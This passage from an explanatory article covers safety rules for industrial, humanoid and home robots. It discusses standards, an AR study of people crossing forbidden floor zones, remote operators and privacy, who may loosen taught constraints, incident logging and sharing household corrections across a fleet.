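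The revision sets lower reliability requirements for weak robots. A Class I robot has moving parts of at most 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 N and a top speed of 250 mm/s, and its safety functions need only level b. All other robots are Class II and need level d. The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application. For example, an arm that can safely hold a sponge beside a worker may not be safe holding a blade.

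### Machines that learn, and machines that balance

The EU listed both parts of ISO 10218 in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so manufacturers who follow them can presume that they meet the corresponding requirements of the Machinery Directive. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), due to replace that directive on 20 January 2027, explicitly covers machines whose behaviour changes through learning. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

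Under the regulation, manufacturers set the limits of the safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. These rules easily accommodate a worker who teaches an arm to keep a greater distance, but not one who reduces the engineers' minimum. If a safety function relies on machine learning that continues to evolve, an independent body must assess it. Using taught constraints only to add restrictions may therefore also be legally simpler.

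Many humanoid robots fall over when they lose power, and one that is 1.7 m tall can hit someone standing 1.5 m away. An emergency stop that cuts the power could therefore injure the person who pressed it, and a minimum distance measured from an upright robot may be too short.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* will cover such machines, but it was still a committee draft in June 2026. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests publication around mid-2028. The draft applies only to industrial settings and excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. China already has a national standard specifically for humanoids, according to Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations*.

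Researchers have been slow to address these questions. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards or cybersecurity.

### When people cross a forbidden floor

Engineers can also keep people and robots apart by showing people where not to walk. In *Human Non-Compliance with Robot Spatial Ownership Communicated via Augmented Reality*, Chang, Luebbers and colleagues tested this with 20 students, who collected parts from bins while a drone flew around the room. A headset showed the students a grid of 1.5 m squares on the floor. Blue squares belonged to the students, red ones to the drone, and yellow ones to neither. The researchers told them to walk only on blue.

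Partway through, while each participant was at a distant bin, the blue path back disappeared for 60 seconds without explanation. Five of the 20 (25%) deliberately walked back across red and yellow squares. With so few people, the true rate could be between about 9% and 49%, but even 9% is far too high for a safeguard that depends on people obeying it. Two of the five were among the ten who shared the floor with the drone, and three were among the ten who took turns with it.

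Their reasons were understandable. One assumed there was a glitch, another could see that the way was clear, and a third felt they were faster than the drone. Others looked for workarounds, with eleven pressing the "Home" button and two considering walking around the outside of the grid.

All 20 participants reported feeling safe, rating their safety 4.7 out of 5 on average. The ratings were identical in the two groups, although those who shared the floor were closer to the drone on average (3.7 m compared with 4.4 m). People's sense of safety may therefore be a poor measure of the actual danger. One participant said that the grid hid the drone, so a display can itself create a risk.

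Chang and colleagues recommend warning people who leave the path, showing them what the system is doing and training them for unexpected behaviour. Four participants suggested a countdown, which might also have persuaded some people to wait. At the shared bench, a display can show where the arm is about to move, but sensors still have to slow or stop the arm when a worker crosses the line.

### Home robots and their remote operators

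Part 1 of ISO 10218 excludes consumer products and assumes that only working adults are present. Home robots come under ISO 13482, whose revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee's criticism that the proposed revision sets no limits, test methods or means of enforcement.

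The constraints owners know best are probably no-go zones, which many robot vacuums let them draw in an app. A vacuum has one fixed task, so a zone on a floor map covers much of what its owner needs. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) gives the example of someone asking a general-purpose robot to tidy the living room before visitors arrive but to leave a puzzle on the table. Leaving the puzzle is a constraint, but the instruction doesn't specify whether the robot may lift the puzzle to wipe the table.

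Home robots still rely on people for part of their work. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that 1X sells its NEO humanoid with remote supervision by an expert for chores the robot cannot yet do alone. Figure's robot completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 homes it had not seen before. Any attempt that needed a safety intervention counted as a failure, so the other 44% includes these attempts as well as unfinished chores. De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, describes a humanoid cleaner from Tau Robotics that costs $30 an hour. A customer in San Francisco said it did a solid job, but a remote operator was controlling it.

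The operator's commands should pass through the same filter as the planner's. An operator working through cameras may not see the robot's elbow or know that a resident dislikes having the robot's arm near their face. Even attentive supervisors miss some errors. The operator's takeovers also reflect the company's idea of a comfortable distance, so they should not overwrite a distance a resident has taught the robot.

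Residents also need a way to stop the robot themselves. A spoken or gestured "stop" is convenient, but the robot may not recognise it. A button on the robot is more dependable, but residents have to approach a misbehaving machine to press it. A separate wireless button would solve this, provided the robot also stops safely if it loses the signal. For a humanoid, stopping safely means keeping its balance or lowering itself to the floor.

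### What a remote worker needs to see

A remote worker who corrects a robot may see bedrooms, medicines, computer screens and visitors who never agreed to it. 苏 (2026), in *居家机器人，何时进家门？*, an article on when robots will enter the home, reports three privacy rules from Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics at a research institute in Shenzhen:

- Process images and make decisions on the robot where possible, and send less sensitive information to the cloud.
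- Collect only what the task requires.
- Protect the data with separate hardware, encryption, access controls and audits.

Remote control conflicts with the first rule because a worker elsewhere has to see the scene, so the second rule matters more. To steer a cup around a laptop, the worker needs to see the positions and shapes of objects, but not the text on the screen. Blurring people completely would be dangerous, since the worker has to see a child's hand to avoid it. The robot could instead send a sharp outline of each person without the face.

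Residents should approve each remote session and be able to end it at any time. A light on the robot should show everyone in the room, including guests, that someone is connected. The constraints that people teach the robot also need protection, because a forbidden zone around a bed or a rule about medicine reveals something about the household even without video.

### Who may change a constraint

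Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 standard distinguishes the operator, who performs tasks with the robot, from the user, the organisation responsible for its operation. In a factory, an employer can therefore decide who may change what. A household has no such hierarchy, so its robot needs explicit rules. One reasonable scheme makes a constraint easier to tighten than to loosen:

| Change | Who may make it | When it takes effect |
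|---|---|---|
| Stop the robot | Anyone present | Immediately |
| Add or tighten a constraint | Any resident, or a guest for the length of the visit | Immediately |
| Relax or delete a constraint | The person it protects, or the owner of the object it protects | After new tests |
| Change a certified limit | The manufacturer or a safety engineer | After a new risk assessment |

It makes sense for adding a constraint to be easier than removing one, because a mistaken removal can let the robot hurt someone, while a mistaken addition usually makes it less useful. A remote worker should be able to stop the robot or tighten a constraint during a session, but not relax one. A parent would have to decide for a young child.

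Adding constraints can also cause harm. If one resident forbids the robot to enter the room where another keeps their medicine, applying the stricter rule would deprive the second resident of it. The robot should tell both residents about the conflict when the rule is added, so that they can settle it before anyone needs a dose. New constraints that affect other people could expire after a day unless those people agree to them.

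Disagreements about distance are easier to resolve if the robot stores a separate limit for each person. If Anna accepts 60 cm and Ben wants 120 cm, the robot can keep a different distance from each, and use 120 cm when it can't tell who is nearby. But if they sit side by side, 80 cm apart, a robot that stops 60 cm in front of Anna is only 100 cm from Ben. It could serve Anna from the side farther from Ben, put the cup on a side table outside Ben's limit, or ask him for a one-time exception. It should not use the average of 90 cm, which Ben has never accepted.

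### What an investigator would need

Suppose the coffee arm spills a drink on the laptop despite a rule against crossing it. Someone may have deleted the rule, the camera software may have mistaken the laptop for a book, or the learned boundary may have been in the wrong place. A remote worker may also have been in control. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need a record of:

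- the command from the planner or person, the command the filter passed on, and the movement the motors made
- who or what was in control, and whether anyone was supervising
- the objects the robot recognised, their estimated positions, and the value of each barrier
- the constraints in force, with the author and date of every change
- the version of each piece of software, and any stop or warning

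Saving 200 bytes of such data 100 times a second produces 72 MB an hour, or about 17 GB in a month of eight-hour days, which is small enough to store on the robot. Video takes up more space and is more intrusive, so the robot could keep only the seconds around a stop, a takeover or a collision. Some video is still necessary, because people cannot tell from the robot's own position estimates that its camera software was wrong.

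The Machinery Regulation similarly requires a log of software interventions and safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload. For learning machines with software-based safety systems, it also requires data on safety decisions to be kept for one year.

Nobody who can change a constraint should be able to edit the log. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard includes checksums to verify the settings of safety functions. A checksum is a short code computed from the settings, so changing any of them will almost certainly change the code. Recording a checksum of the taught constraints each time the robot starts would show whether someone had changed them without leaving an entry in the log.

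### Should one household's corrections change every robot?

Manufacturers benefit from collecting corrections from many homes, since one home rarely produces enough examples of spills or near misses. But one person's limit can be wrong for everyone else. If nine households accept a distance of 50 cm and a tenth needs 120 cm, the average is 57 cm, less than half of what the tenth needs. A shared model trained on all ten would mostly reflect the majority.

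*Physical AI* describes a structure that avoids this. A robot can store experience in its memory without changing the trained model, and training happens separately. A newly trained model must pass validation before release, and release alone does not activate it on any robot. A household's distances, zones and exceptions could therefore stay in the local memory, where they would survive a model update.

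If users consent, the manufacturer could use their corrections to improve skills that robots need in every home, such as recognising a laptop or noticing that a cup is about to tip. It should first remove details of the home from the data. It should also check unusual corrections by hand, because one mistaken label could otherwise affect thousands of robots.

Manufacturers should act on evidence of danger more quickly than on owners' preferences. If a robot arm in one home catches a child's sleeve, the manufacturer should investigate and, if necessary, tighten the limits on every robot of that model without waiting for similar reports. If owners find a limit annoying, the manufacturer would need a new risk assessment before relaxing it on every robot, however many corrections supported the change.
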